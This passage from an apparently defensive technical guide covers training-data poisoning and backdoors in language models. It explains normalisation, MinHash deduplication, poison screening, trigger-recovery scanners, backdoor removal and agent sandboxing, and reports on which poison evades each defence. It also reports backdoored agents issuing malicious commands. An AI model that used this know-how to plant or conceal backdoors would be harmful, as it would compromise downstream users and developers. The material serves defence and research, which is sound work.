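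A developer who wants a model to cope with look-alikes could clean the corpus first, then add altered copies of trusted texts with the right answers. This would train the model on look-alikes without the attacker's examples, though Mady and colleagues did not test it. They worked only with English, and their normalisation removed all accents, which would turn "résumé" into "resume" and delete some of the vowel signs in Hindi.

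### Using the same normalisation in training and in use

The first row of the table shows what can happen when a model trains on normalised text but receives raw text. The model has learned no look-alike trigger, but it has also not learned to handle altered spellings.

The reverse mismatch is more dangerous. Suppose a company trains a model on raw text that plants a backdoor triggered by a look-alike character, but its chatbot normalises every message. If the normalisation converts that character, the trigger never reaches the model, and tests through the chatbot won't reveal the backdoor. If the company then publishes the model, anyone who runs it without the same normalisation gets a working backdoor.

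Building normalisation into the tokenizer, as XGLM does, avoids both mismatches, because the tokenizer normally comes with the model. It also makes the losses permanent, so NFC is a better choice than NFKC for a general model's tokenizer. The software should normalise the complete input, after adding any instructions or documents to the user's message. Joining two normalised strings can produce an unnormalised one, for instance if the second begins with an accent.

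### What normalisation leaves behind

Even when normalisation removes a trigger, the poisoned example stays in the corpus. In Li and colleagues' experiment with toxic comments, the largest poisoned set had 876 insults labelled "non-toxic", and restoring the Latin letters would not correct those labels. The training data also contained about 14,600 correctly labelled toxic comments, so roughly 6% of them would have a copy with the opposite label. These contradictions would be ordinary label noise and would probably do little harm.

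Normalisation has no effect on a trigger made of ordinary characters, because all four forms leave basic English letters, digits and punctuation as they are. The file path that triggered Hu and colleagues' malicious command would pass through every step in this section unchanged. Finding a trigger like that requires looking at which strings are rare and what follows them.

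## Removing duplicates, and what that does to poison

Removing duplicates may later eliminate poisoned text that normalisation leaves unchanged, if the corpus contains several copies of it. Developers deduplicate most web corpora, mainly to save computing time and get a better model. Deduplication works well against identical copies, less well against altered ones, and hardly at all against poison written as many different documents.

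### Exact copies and repeated passages

The simplest method compares hashes. *The Nordic Pile* (2023), which describes a corpus of Nordic languages, hashes each document and drops any whose hash matches an earlier one. If someone put the same poisoned text on 250 websites, only one copy would remain. But a single look-alike character changes the hash, so this method keeps both an altered page and its original.

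Documents can also share a passage and differ elsewhere. In *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*, Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2021) find such passages with a suffix array. They join the whole dataset into one string and sort all its endings alphabetically. For "banana", the sorted endings are "a", "ana", "anana", "banana", "na" and "nana". Sorting puts endings that start the same way next to each other, so a program can find repeated text by comparing only neighbours.

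"Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better" describes removing repeats of at least 50 tokens. In C4, a public web corpus, 7.18% of tokens were in such repeats, even though C4's makers had already removed duplicates. One 61-word sentence about wedding designs occurred 61,036 times.

Because the match has to be exact, a look-alike character in the middle of a 90-token passage would leave two shorter matches, both too short to be removed. Lee and colleagues warn that the method may also delete the credit to a text's author and keep the text, because such credits are often repeated across documents.

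### How MinHash finds near-copies

To find documents that are similar but not identical, most developers use MinHash. It treats a document as a set of short overlapping sequences, often five words long. The Jaccard similarity of two sets $A$ and $B$ is the number of sequences they share divided by the number in either:

$$J(A,B)=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}$$

Nobody can calculate this for every pair among billions of documents, so the program uses a shortcut:

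1. It converts every sequence in a document to a number with a hash function and keeps only the smallest number.
2. It repeats this with many different hash functions, which gives each document a short list of numbers.
3. It divides the list into $b$ bands of $r$ numbers each.
4. It treats two documents as possible duplicates if they agree on every number in at least one band.

For any one hash function, each sequence in the two documents is equally likely to get the smallest number. The documents agree if that sequence is one they share, which happens with probability $s = J(A,B)$. They agree on a whole band with probability $s^r$ and fail to agree on any band with probability $(1-s^r)^b$. The probability of a match is therefore

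$$P=1-(1-s^r)^b$$

*The FineWeb Datasets* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2024) uses five-word sequences and 112 hash functions, split into 14 bands of 8. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) uses 450 bands of 20, which takes far more computation but separates similar from dissimilar pairs more sharply.

### A page with a few altered words

Suppose a page has 200 words and therefore 196 five-word sequences, all different. An altered word in the middle of the page changes the five sequences that contain it. The altered page then shares 191 sequences with the original, and the two pages have 201 different sequences between them, so their similarity is 191/201, or 0.95. If the altered words are far enough apart not to share a sequence, the formula gives these results:

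| Altered words | Shared / all sequences | Similarity | Match with FineWeb's settings | Match with RefinedWeb's settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 191 / 201 | 0.95 | over 99.99% | over 99.99% |
| 3 | 181 / 211 | 0.86 | 99.2% | over 99.99% |
| 5 | 171 / 221 | 0.77 | 85% | 93% |
| 10 | 146 / 246 | 0.59 | 20% | 1.3% |

Ten altered words make up only 5% of the page but change a quarter of its sequences. Settings that need more computation give a worse result here, because they are better at rejecting pairs with a similarity below about 0.75.

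Some pipelines add a second check based on edit distance, the number of insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one text into the other. Lee and colleagues require an edit similarity above 0.8, and the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar check in a current pipeline. The page with ten alterations has an edit similarity of 1 − 10/200, or 0.95, measured in words, so it would easily qualify as a duplicate. But the check only runs on pairs that MinHash has flagged, and with FineWeb's settings MinHash would miss this pair four times out of five.

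Shorter sequences help. *SomaliWeb v1* (2026) uses three words, which would raise the similarity to 0.74. That still falls short of the 0.8 it requires in a final exact comparison. *Mix, MinHash, and Match* (2025) uses sequences of five characters, with the same 14 bands of 8 as FineWeb. If the page has 1,200 characters and each altered word contains one look-alike, the ten edits change only about 50 of nearly 1,200 sequences. The similarity is then around 0.92 and a match is almost certain. (This is a rough figure, since short character sequences often repeat within a page.)

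### Normalising before comparing

If the copies differ only in look-alike or invisible characters, normalising them first makes them identical, so even the simplest hash comparison finds them. The normalisation has to cover the characters used. Unicode's skeletons would handle Cyrillic look-alikes, which NFKC does not convert to Latin letters.

The developer can do this on a temporary copy and leave the stored text unchanged. *Institutional Books* (2026), a pipeline for scanned books, compares pages this way, reducing each to a simplified string before looking for duplicates. Skeletons damage ordinary text, but they work for finding duplicates because two whole pages that differ only in "modem" and "modern" are near-copies anyway.

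This matters most when much of a document is altered. The word-level watermark that Wei and colleagues tested changes most of the words in a document, but always in the same way, so two copies of a marked page would match each other. Neither would match the clean original unless the program normalised the text first.

After finding a group of copies, the program keeps one. Penedo and colleagues choose it at random, and *Mix, MinHash, and Match* keeps the first one processed. If a group contains one clean page and nine altered copies, a random choice has a 90% chance of removing the original and leaving poison in the corpus. Keeping the version with the fewest out-of-place characters would avoid this when the poison is look-alike characters, but not when it is a changed sentence.

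The developer should therefore count unusual characters before removing duplicates, because afterwards it is no longer possible to see that 270 pages had the same odd spelling. The next steps are to make normalised copies for comparison, remove the duplicates, and then clean the remaining text.

*Fine PT-PT Web* (2026), which describes a corpus of European Portuguese, keeps the size of each group of duplicates in the document's record, which is useful evidence for a later investigation. But the pipeline also turns group size into an optional training weight, so a page with many copies counts for more, up to a cap. A developer who uses those weights restores some of the influence that copied pages lost in deduplication.

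### Deduplicating the whole corpus or one crawl at a time

Removing more duplicates does not always produce a better corpus. Penedo and colleagues first removed near-copies across all 96 Common Crawl releases they used, which deleted up to 90% of the text in the oldest releases. When they trained separate models on the kept and deleted text from one 2013 release, the deleted text proved better because the kept text contained more advertisements and lists of keywords. They then deduplicated each release separately, which left 20 trillion tokens instead of 4 trillion and produced better models.

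Deduplicating each release separately leaves one copy of a page in every release that includes it, so a single poisoned page that stays online for years could occur dozens of times in the corpus. Ettinger and colleagues prevented this by deduplicating Olmo 3's web text across all releases, although their pipeline later repeats the pages with the highest quality scores.

### Fewer copies, less memorisation

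To measure how deduplication changes a model, Lee and colleagues also trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on three versions of C4 and had each model write 100,000 texts without a prompt. After one pass through the original C4, 1.9% of the model's output tokens were in passages of at least 50 tokens copied from the training data. The share was 0.19% for the model trained on C4 with near-copies removed and 0.14% for the one trained on C4 with repeated passages removed.

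*Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022) confirmed that the models trained on deduplicated text memorised less, but noted that any method fast enough for hundreds of gigabytes of text will miss some duplicates. These results are about word-for-word copying of training text. They suggest that removing duplicates also removes much of the influence of copied poison, but neither paper tested a backdoor.

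### Altered copies still count

Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2026) show in *The mosaic memory of large language models* that altered copies of a passage help a model memorise it, though researchers had long mostly attributed memorisation to exact repeats. The team generated 200 passages of 100 tokens and inserted half of them into public-domain books. Each inserted passage appeared ten times, once in its original form and nine times with changes. They then continued training four open models, with one to three billion parameters, on the books.

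To measure memorisation, they checked how reliably a test based on the model's loss could separate the inserted passages from the others. They repeated the experiment with different numbers of exact copies, which let them calculate how much of an exact copy each altered one was worth:

| Change to the 100-token passage | Worth of one altered copy, in exact copies |
|---|---|
| One random token inserted between blocks of 20 | 0.83 |
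| 10 tokens replaced | 0.60 to 0.65 |
| Order reversed for 10% of token pairs | about 0.53 |
| Paraphrased by a language model | 0.13 to 0.34 |
| 50 tokens replaced | 0.13 to 0.19 |

So two copies with a tenth of their tokens replaced add more to memorisation than one exact copy. Shilov and colleagues didn't test look-alike characters, which usually turn one token into several. But the page with ten altered words would probably still add more than half as much to memorisation as an exact copy, even though MinHash would usually fail to match it with the original.

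The researchers also looked for altered copies in SlimPajama, a corpus of 627 billion tokens whose makers had already removed near-identical documents. They picked 100 passages that each occurred about 1,000 times, and estimated that the corpus contained another 4,000 versions of each within 14 token edits. Removing exact repeats of 50 tokens would still leave about 2,500 versions within 20 edits. These estimates come from scanning 5% of the corpus. The researchers chose passages with many repeats, so an average passage will have far fewer altered copies.

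Most such copies are presumably not poison. One group consists of Wikipedia articles about French communes, which follow a template and differ only in the name and a few facts. A filter strict enough to merge them would delete real information about hundreds of places.

Memorisation in these experiments depended mainly on shared wording. Replacing ten tokens with plausible alternatives instead of random ones raised a copy's contribution to memorisation only from 0.54 to 0.65. Paraphrases contributed more when they kept more of the original's four-token sequences. Paraphrased poison may still be harmful, because the experiment measured how well a model remembers one particular passage, and an attacker may only need the model to learn the message. Hu and colleagues planted their command backdoor with about half a million differently worded documents.

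### The same message in different documents

Deduplication fails against poison that is worded differently in each document, because the documents share little text. Two articles that make the same false claim about a vaccine in their own words may have hardly any five-word sequences in common, so their Jaccard similarity is close to zero.

Deduplication can miss even identical poison if it is a small part of a larger page. When Graf and colleagues tested poisoned comments, a document-level deduplication filter did not affect how many survived. If two unrelated 1,000-word pages contain the same 38-word comment, they share only 34 sequences out of 1,958. That is a similarity of 0.017, so the chance of a match is practically zero.

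The filter could remove such a comment by luck. If the corpus also contains an earlier copy of the page without the comment, the two versions have a similarity of about 0.96 and will almost certainly match. The poison then survives only if the program keeps the version with the comment.

Comparing smaller units of text would catch more identical comments. But the comments averaged 37.5 words (about 50 tokens), so a search using the usual length limit for repeated passages would catch only some of them. In tests reported in *LSHBloom* (2024), the paragraph-comparison method from an earlier Dolma corpus found fewer than 40% of duplicate documents. Graf and colleagues add that a language model can easily produce many comments that are not duplicates.

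### Removing documents with the same meaning

A developer can also compare what documents mean. A language model converts each document to an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts on similar subjects, and a program removes documents whose embeddings are very close. Shilov and colleagues cite earlier work in which this made training small models up to 15% more efficient. They suspect that stricter matching of wording might do even better, since models memorise mostly wording.

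*SemHash-LLM* (2026) shows how this can work on a large scale. One stage shortens each document's embedding to 64 bits and looks for pairs that differ in fewer than eight of them. This is a rough filter, because even if the bits were random, a corpus of ten billion documents would contain about two billion such pairs by chance. Further stages narrow the selection, and a neural network makes the final decision on the remaining pairs, less than 1% of the total.

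The harder errors are systematic. Two newspapers' reports on the same election are close in meaning, but a reader would want both. A page claiming that a vaccine is dangerous may also be close to a page that quotes the claim to refute it. If the program keeps only one, it may keep the false claim and remove the refutation. This could make poisoning with false facts more effective, because accurate text counteracts it.

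Groups of similar documents are more useful as a list for reviewers. Fifty new websites that all recommend the same unusual command in different words would stand out, and a reviewer could check who owns them. For ordinary subjects, the groups would be far too large to read.

### Rewriting the corpus

When developers have a language model rewrite web pages to improve the text, the rewriting also removes some kinds of poison. In Graf and colleagues' test, GPT-4o-mini paraphrased pages that had passed the quality filter, rewriting up to 225 words at a time in the style of Wikipedia.

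| Planted text | What they looked for afterwards | Pages that kept it |
|---|---|---|
| A question repeated word for word after a trigger | The repetition | 1.0% |
| Random characters after a trigger | The trigger and random characters | 1.2% |
| A harmful answer after a trigger | The trigger | 6.7% |
| A harmful answer after a trigger | The harmful content | 70.0% |
| A claim that one company is better than another | The claim | 65.3% |

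At these rates, about three of 250 pages with a gibberish backdoor would still work as intended after rewriting, compared with about 163 of 250 pages with a planted claim. Rewriting therefore filters out odd strings much more effectively than planted claims. With the harmful answers, the rewriting model usually dropped the trigger but kept the content. Those rewrites no longer teach a model to respond to the trigger, but they are still harmful text.

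The triggers in this test were meaningless strings, which a paraphrasing model is likely to leave out. The most effective poison in Hu and colleagues' experiments was prose about an ordinary file path, so the trigger was part of the meaning. A faithful paraphrase would probably keep it, though nobody seems to have tested this.

Rewriting also interferes with deduplication. If the corpus still contains ten copies of a poisoned page, the model may turn them into ten differently worded pages, which MinHash can no longer match. Developers who rewrite their data should therefore remove duplicates first. Generating several versions of each page to get more training text may also multiply any false claim that survives the rewriting.

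## Screening for remaining poison and testing the trained model

Poison that uses ordinary characters and is worded differently in each document can pass both normalisation and deduplication. The developer can still score every document for signs of poison before training and test the model afterwards. Such screening and testing have worked well against crude attacks but much less well against subtle ones.

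### Hundreds of false alarms for each true one

Suppose 250 poisoned documents remain in a corpus of 100 million, and a screen catches 99% of poisoned documents and wrongly flags 0.1% of clean ones.

| | In the corpus | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned documents | 250 | about 248 |
| Clean documents | 99,999,750 | about 100,000 |

Only about one alarm in 400 is true. This share is the screen's precision. If $\pi$ is the share of documents with poison, $t$ the share of poison that the screen catches and $f$ the share of clean documents that it wrongly flags, then

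$$\text{precision}=\frac{\pi t}{\pi t+(1-\pi)f}$$

Clean documents outnumber poisoned ones by 400,000 to one here, so a screen with even a very small false-positive rate $f$ raises far more false alarms than true ones, which statisticians call the base-rate problem.

A person who spent one minute on each alarm would need about 1,670 hours, or 42 working weeks. After hundreds of harmless pages, the reviewer might also miss a poisoned one that reads like a normal technical note. For half of the alarms to be true, the screen could wrongly flag only about 2.5 clean documents per million.

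Deleting all flagged text without reading it would remove only 0.1% of the corpus. But screens tend to flag unusual text, so most of what is lost may be dialects, poetry or text in languages with few speakers. The developer also learns nothing about who planted the poison.

A second screen helps if it makes different mistakes. If its error rates matched the first screen's and its mistakes were fully independent, both screens would flag 245 poisoned documents and only about 100 clean ones. Real screens are rarely independent, because the same unusual pages tend to trigger both. Grouping the alarms by website or shared phrase is more practical, since a reviewer can then judge a whole group after reading a few documents.

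### Four kinds of screen

| Screen | How it works | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Word frequency | Compares how often each word occurs in the data and in a trusted collection | Poison made of common words |
| Anomaly score | Learns what normal text looks like and flags text that differs from it | Poison that resembles normal text |
| Language-model judge | A model reads each example and decides whether it looks harmful or out of place | Poison that is harmless when read one example at a time |
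| Influence on training | Estimates how much an example pushes the model towards a given behaviour | Behaviour that nobody thought to test |

Influence comes closest to what matters, because it concerns the effect of a document and not its appearance. One training step on a document $z$, with learning rate $\eta$, changes the model's parameters by $-\eta\nabla\ell(z)$, where $\nabla\ell(z)$ is the gradient of the loss. The loss on some unwanted answer $q$ then changes by about

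$$-\eta\,\nabla\ell(q)\cdot\nabla\ell(z)$$

If this number is strongly negative, training on $z$ makes the unwanted answer more likely. The developer has to choose $q$ first, which is impossible for an unknown backdoor, and calculating a gradient for each of 100 million documents takes a lot of compute.

### Poison that reads like ordinary answers

*Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) tested several screens on fine-tuning data. The poisoned examples are short answers to everyday questions. Models trained on them come to favour one subject (Catholicism, Stalin, Ronald Reagan or the United Kingdom), although the answers do not openly praise it.

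The researchers made a basic and an informed version of each screen. The basic version looks for poisoning in general. The informed version gets information that no real defender would have: a full description of the attack and its target for the judge, and a clean version of the same dataset for the word-frequency screen to compare against.

| Test | Word frequency | Language-model judge |
|---|---|---|
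| Poison caught in an older backdoor dataset with an odd trigger word (basic version) | 100% | 100% |
| Clean examples wrongly flagged (basic version) | 3.6% | 7.8% |
| Phantom Transfer poison caught (basic version) | 4.1% to 5.1% | 0.1% to 1.2% |
| Phantom Transfer poison caught (informed version) | 4.3% to 5.4% | 1.4% to 5.8% |

The screens work on crude poison, but they flagged the new poison about as often as clean text, or less often. The developer therefore could learn almost nothing from a flag about whether a text was poisoned.

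To test whether the screens weakened the attack, the researchers trained models on the remaining data and asked each to name its favourite thing of a given kind, wording the question 50 ways. GPT-4.1 trained on the Catholicism data named Catholicism in 64% of answers after the researchers removed a random tenth of the examples, and in 66% after the informed judge removed examples instead. It named Catholicism in 44% of answers when another model had paraphrased every training answer.

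Paraphrasing had a large effect in some cases, although the paper calls it marginal. In the smaller GPT-4.1 mini, it cut the rate for Reagan from 78% to 24%. Four screens that compared embeddings left rates between 30% and 82% in that model. A classifier trained on labelled examples of the same poison stopped only the Stalin attack.

In most of these tests, every example in the dataset was poisoned. The attack's strength also depended on the poisoned share, since 2,000 poisoned examples out of 5,000 worked as well as 4,000 out of 10,000. Souly and colleagues' gibberish backdoor, by contrast, depended on the number of poisoned documents. *Phantom Transfer* is therefore a strong warning about ready-made fine-tuning datasets, but it doesn't suggest that a few hundred web pages could have the same effect in a pretraining corpus.

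### A hundred bad examples among five thousand

In *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning*, Furukawa and Oprea (2026) tested a dataset with far less poison, 100 poisoned examples among 5,040 clean ones about mathematics. The attack makes the trained model more likely to repeat questions that other people contributed. The poisoned examples are sensible questions and answers with nothing harmful in them.

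The researchers report F1, which combines precision with recall, the share of poison that a screen catches:

$$F_1=\frac{2\times\text{precision}\times\text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}}$$

The score ranges from 0 to 1 and is high only when both of its components are high. The tests covered three anomaly detectors, each applied to the questions, the answers, and both together, plus a language-model judge. Five of these ten setups found no poison.

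| Screen | Best result | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| CVDD (anomaly detector) | on answers | 0.378 |
| DATE (anomaly detector) | on questions | 0.038 |
| SIK (anomaly detector) | on answers | 0.020 |
| Language-model judge | on both together | 0.024 |

CVDD had a precision of 0.369 and a recall of 0.388, so it missed most of the poison, and most of the examples it flagged were clean. It might still be useful for a dataset of 5,000 examples, where someone can read all of the roughly 100 it flagged.

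The same detector would be useless for reviewing a web corpus. Its figures imply that it wrongly flagged about 1.3% of clean examples. With that false-positive rate and the same detection rate, a corpus of 100 million documents with 250 poisoned ones would produce 97 true alarms and 1.3 million false ones. An F1 score measured on a small dataset with 2% poison is therefore a poor guide to performance on a large one with almost none.

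### Screening pairs of images and text

*TraceGuard* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) looks for a property that an attacker can't easily disguise. A small amount of poison has no effect unless it pushes the model in one direction. Measuring that push directly would require the trained model, so *TraceGuard* looks for traces of it in the data.

For each image-text pair, TraceGuard finds other pairs with similar images and other pairs with similar text. If an attacker has put the same false description on pictures of many different things, those pairs have similar text but very different images. The program also checks how often a phrase recurs and whether deleting it makes the text fit the images better. It ranks the pairs by several combinations of such measures and flags those near the top of several rankings as suspicious. It then refines this selection and uses the data to set how many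 pairs to remove.

Across 19 attack set-ups, it removed an average of 98.4% of the poison and 5.4% of the clean pairs. The best earlier filter in the comparison removed 46.9% of the poison and 23.0% of the clean pairs. In models trained on the filtered data, the attacks succeeded at most 1% of the time in 13 of the 19 set-ups, although one of those 13 attacks had hardly worked before filtering.

A defense can perform well on average and still fail against a particular attack. In one case, TraceGuard removed 91% of the poison, but the remaining 9% was enough for the attack to succeed 94.0% of the time, compared with 93.1% before the removal. In a separate test of the same attack, removing all of the poison lowered the success rate to 1.55%.

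TraceGuard missed the poison at all four rates below 5% that the researchers tried. This is a concern for web data, where the poison could be 250 documents in 100 million, or 0.00025%. TraceGuard also removed 5% to 10% of the data in datasets that contained no poison, and 20% of a clean dataset from mixed sources. An attacker who knew the method could sometimes evade it. The method suits a moderately sized dataset of images and captions from an untrusted supplier. It would need redesigning for plain text, which has no images to compare with the words.

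### A behaviour that the corpus does not contain

*Winter Soldier* (Bouaziz, Videau and colleagues, 2026) shows why searching a corpus for a known trigger can fail. Like Wei and colleagues with their look-alike watermark, Bouaziz and colleagues wanted to help publishers prove that someone had trained on their data. They taught models a secret, made up of a long random prompt and a short random answer, without including either in full in the corpus. They did this by using an optimisation program to generate other texts whose combined effect on training resembled that of the secret.

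They trained models with up to 1.4 billion parameters from scratch, and the added texts made up less than 0.005% of the tokens. To test a model, they gave it the secret prompt and checked whether each token of the secret answer was among its 20 most likely next tokens. The vocabulary had 49,136 tokens, so the chance that an untrained guess would match a whole five-token answer is

$$\left(\frac{20}{49{,}136}\right)^5\approx 1.1\times 10^{-17}$$

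For the largest model, the combined result for four secrets had a p-value of about $10^{-55}$. The models scored normally on standard benchmarks, and fine-tuning on a billion clean tokens did not remove the secret.

So searching for the complete trigger or answer would find nothing, even though the model had learned both. The paper also states that the poison shares no sequence of tokens with the secret, but the sample it prints repeats short fragments of the secret answer. Someone who already knew what to look for might have found the poison by searching for those fragments.

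A quality filter would probably also remove this poison. The texts are mostly incoherent, and an existing quality classifier rated all of them as low quality. Bouaziz and colleagues did not try to disguise them, and nobody knows whether readable text could have the same effect.

### Recovering a trigger from the model's memory

Standard benchmarks don't reveal backdoors. Hu and colleagues' poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks after pretraining, compared with 58.3% for the clean model. Malware scanners don't detect backdoors either. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) explains that these scanners look for malicious code in a model's files, whereas a backdoor is part of what the model has learned.

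Microsoft's researchers built a different kind of scanner, which uses the model's tendency to memorise its training data. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, describe four steps:

1. Give the model only the marker that normally precedes a user's message, and let it continue. The scanner does this with 510 different sampling settings. Models often respond with examples from their fine-tuning data, including poisoned ones.
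2. Find strings that recur in these outputs.
3. Put pieces of those strings in front of ordinary questions, and score how much each piece affects the model like a trigger.
4. Take the ten best candidates and check whether any of them drastically changes the model's answers.

The score for a candidate $x$ is an average over test questions $p$:

$$L(x)=\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p\in P}\big[\gamma L_{\text{attn}}(x,p)+\delta L_{\text{ent}}(x,p)+\zeta L_{\text{div}}(x,p)\big]$$

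The first term measures the model's attention to the candidate while it processes the question. This is low for a real trigger, because the model handles the trigger almost separately. The second term is low when the model predicts its next words with unusual certainty, and the third is low when its normal answer has become unlikely. The weights $\gamma$, $\delta$ and $\zeta$ set how much each term counts toward the total, and a low total suggests a trigger.

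The scanner found a working trigger in 36 (88%) of the 41 models that answered a trigger with a fixed hostile sentence. In the other five, either the search for recurring strings failed to isolate the trigger or the trigger was not among the ten best candidates. The scanner also detected five of six models that had learned to write insecure code after a trigger. In one of those five, it found a string that did not resemble the planted trigger but still more than doubled the rate of insecure code.

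The scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. That is encouraging, but the sample is small, and a scanner with a 20% false-alarm rate would still have about a 5% chance of the same result. Scanning thousands of shared models, nearly all of them clean, also presents the same base-rate problem as screening documents.

The backdoors also came from fine-tuning, where a model has recently memorised a small dataset. A few hundred documents seen once during pretraining may be much harder to extract, especially after post-training. The search requires no knowledge of the unwanted behaviour, but the last step requires some, because the researchers used one measure for fixed sentences and another for insecure code.

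### Triggers that are not fixed strings

A trigger can also be a topic or a style of writing. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) reports a test of the scanner's premise on a model whose backdoor responds to obsessive messages about Harry Potter. Of 512 texts that the model wrote without a prompt, only one was related to the backdoor. The test covered only the scanner's first step and used a single sampling setting, but it suggests that the text a model has memorized is a poor guide to a trigger with no fixed wording.

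Starting from a known unwanted behaviour, Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to recover triggers of this kind, such as a statement that the year is 2028. They searched for changes to the model's internal activity that produced the behaviour, then interpreted those changes. The method worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

To find a backdoor, a tester may need to know what behaviour it triggers. Hughes, Xing and colleagues argue that every language model contains countless harmless conditional rules, such as answering in Spanish when asked to, so a search for any trigger would mostly find these. They assembled a large set of backdoored models and assumed that the tester knows the attacker's aim. Two methods that optimise a prompt to produce the unwanted behaviour never recovered the planted trigger, but found other strings that worked just as well. A third method, which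 also measures how strongly each token disturbs the parts of the model responsible for refusals, recovered the trigger 42% of the time.

Their backdoored models often behaved oddly in general, and many strings could make them comply with harmful requests. A tester might therefore suspect such a model without finding its trigger. Hu and colleagues' agents lacked this warning sign because they behaved normally on clean inputs.

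Questioning the model has a similar weakness. When Draganov and colleagues questioned a model with a planted liking for Reagan, a second model judged that something was wrong in 100% of tests, compared with 30% for a clean model. The same questions worked much less well on a version that showed the preference only after a trigger. Petri, an automated auditing program, hardly distinguished either version from the clean model.

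### Removing a backdoor that nobody has found

A developer who doesn't know the trigger can still try to weaken any backdoor the model may have. Locphylax, a defence from 2025, first plants a second backdoor whose trigger the developer knows. In experiments, the old and new backdoors then became similar inside the model. The developer next trains the model to answer normally when it encounters the known trigger, which weakens the unknown backdoor too.

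Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, report that making a model unlearn one backdoor also neutralised others. Li and Kim (2026), in *Purifying Generative LLMs from Backdoors without Prior Knowledge or Clean Reference*, point out that most removal methods rely on a known trigger, a clean copy of the model or aggressive fine-tuning. They propose a method that needs neither the trigger nor the clean copy.

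Researchers can measure how well these methods work because they planted the backdoors themselves. A developer who has never found the trigger can't check whether the backdoor is gone. A backdoor for running commands also may not resemble the one the developer plants. Removal is therefore an extra precaution for a model with a doubtful history, but it doesn't justify trusting the model.

A badly chosen method can make a backdoor harder to detect. This happened in a 2024 experiment, cited by Bullwinkel and colleagues, in which researchers trained a model on inputs designed to provoke bad behaviour.

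### Testing with look-alike and invisible characters

A developer worried about character triggers can test for them directly. The following procedure combines findings from several experiments, but nobody has tested it as a whole:

1. Collect a few hundred ordinary requests, including some where a harmful action would be possible.
2. Make copies with one look-alike letter, one full-width letter or one invisible character.
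3. Put the change at the start, in the middle and at the end, because a backdoor may respond mainly to one position, as the 2021 translation backdoor did.
4. Send the text to the model without any software that normalises it first.
5. Repeat the test on a comparison model with different training data.

The comparison matters because look-alikes confuse clean models too. If $B(c)$ is the share of bad answers with the character $c$ and $B(0)$ the share without it, the useful number is

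$$\big[B_{\text{suspect}}(c)-B_{\text{suspect}}(0)\big]-\big[B_{\text{comparison}}(c)-B_{\text{comparison}}(0)\big]$$

In a hypothetical test, a Cyrillic letter might raise the rate of bad answers from 1% to 30% in the suspect model and from 1% to 4% in the other. The 26-percentage-point difference would need an explanation, particularly if similar characters had no such effect.

Testers don't always need the exact trigger. In the smallest models that Bullwinkel and colleagues tested, a single token from a five-token trigger set off the backdoor about half the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that words other than the planted trigger also produced harmful answers. Other models were less likely to respond to inexact triggers, and an attacker could train a model not to respond to them.

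The number of possible tests grows quickly when triggers can combine characters. Trying each of the roughly 6,565 entries in Unicode's look-alike list on 500 requests takes 3.3 million runs, which is feasible for a small model. Trying every pair of entries would take nearly 11 billion runs. A trigger may also require one altered letter in one particular word, or contain no unusual characters at all.

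A tester who knows the trigger can still miss a weak backdoor. The agent that Hu and colleagues trained with 2,500 poisoned documents issued the malicious command in 0.07% of single tries. If each try had that chance independently, a tester who used the trigger 1,000 times would see no malicious command about half the time.

As a rule of thumb, if $n$ tests produce no failures, the true failure rate is probably below $3/n$. After 3,000 clean tests, that limit is 0.1%, but it applies only to inputs like the ones tested. If none of them contained the trigger, the tests don't show how the model responds to it.

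### Limiting what an agent can do

A developer who can't rule out poison in the corpus or a backdoor in the model can still limit the damage. Doing so matters most for agents, because a backdoor like the one Hu and colleagues planted can make them run an attacker's program.

The most useful limits don't depend on recognising the trigger. The agent can run on an isolated machine that holds only the files and passwords it needs. Network rules outside the agent's control can block every address not on a short approved list, so a malicious download fails even if the agent issues the command. An attacker could get around the list by putting a malicious program on a permitted site, such as a public code repository, so the machine should also refuse to run newly downloaded programs without permission.

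Actions that are hard to undo, such as payments, deletions and the publication of code, should require a person's approval. If people also have to approve hundreds of harmless commands a day, they will probably start approving everything out of habit, for the same reason that reviewers struggle with 400 false alarms for each true one. A second model can check routine commands instead, but if it was trained on the same web pages, it may have learned the same backdoor. Fixed rules, or a second model trained on different data, avoid this problem.

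A model can still do harm through permitted actions. A coding agent backdoored to write insecure code could stay within all of these limits and still produce a program with a security hole. Someone has to review and scan that program before it runs anywhere important.
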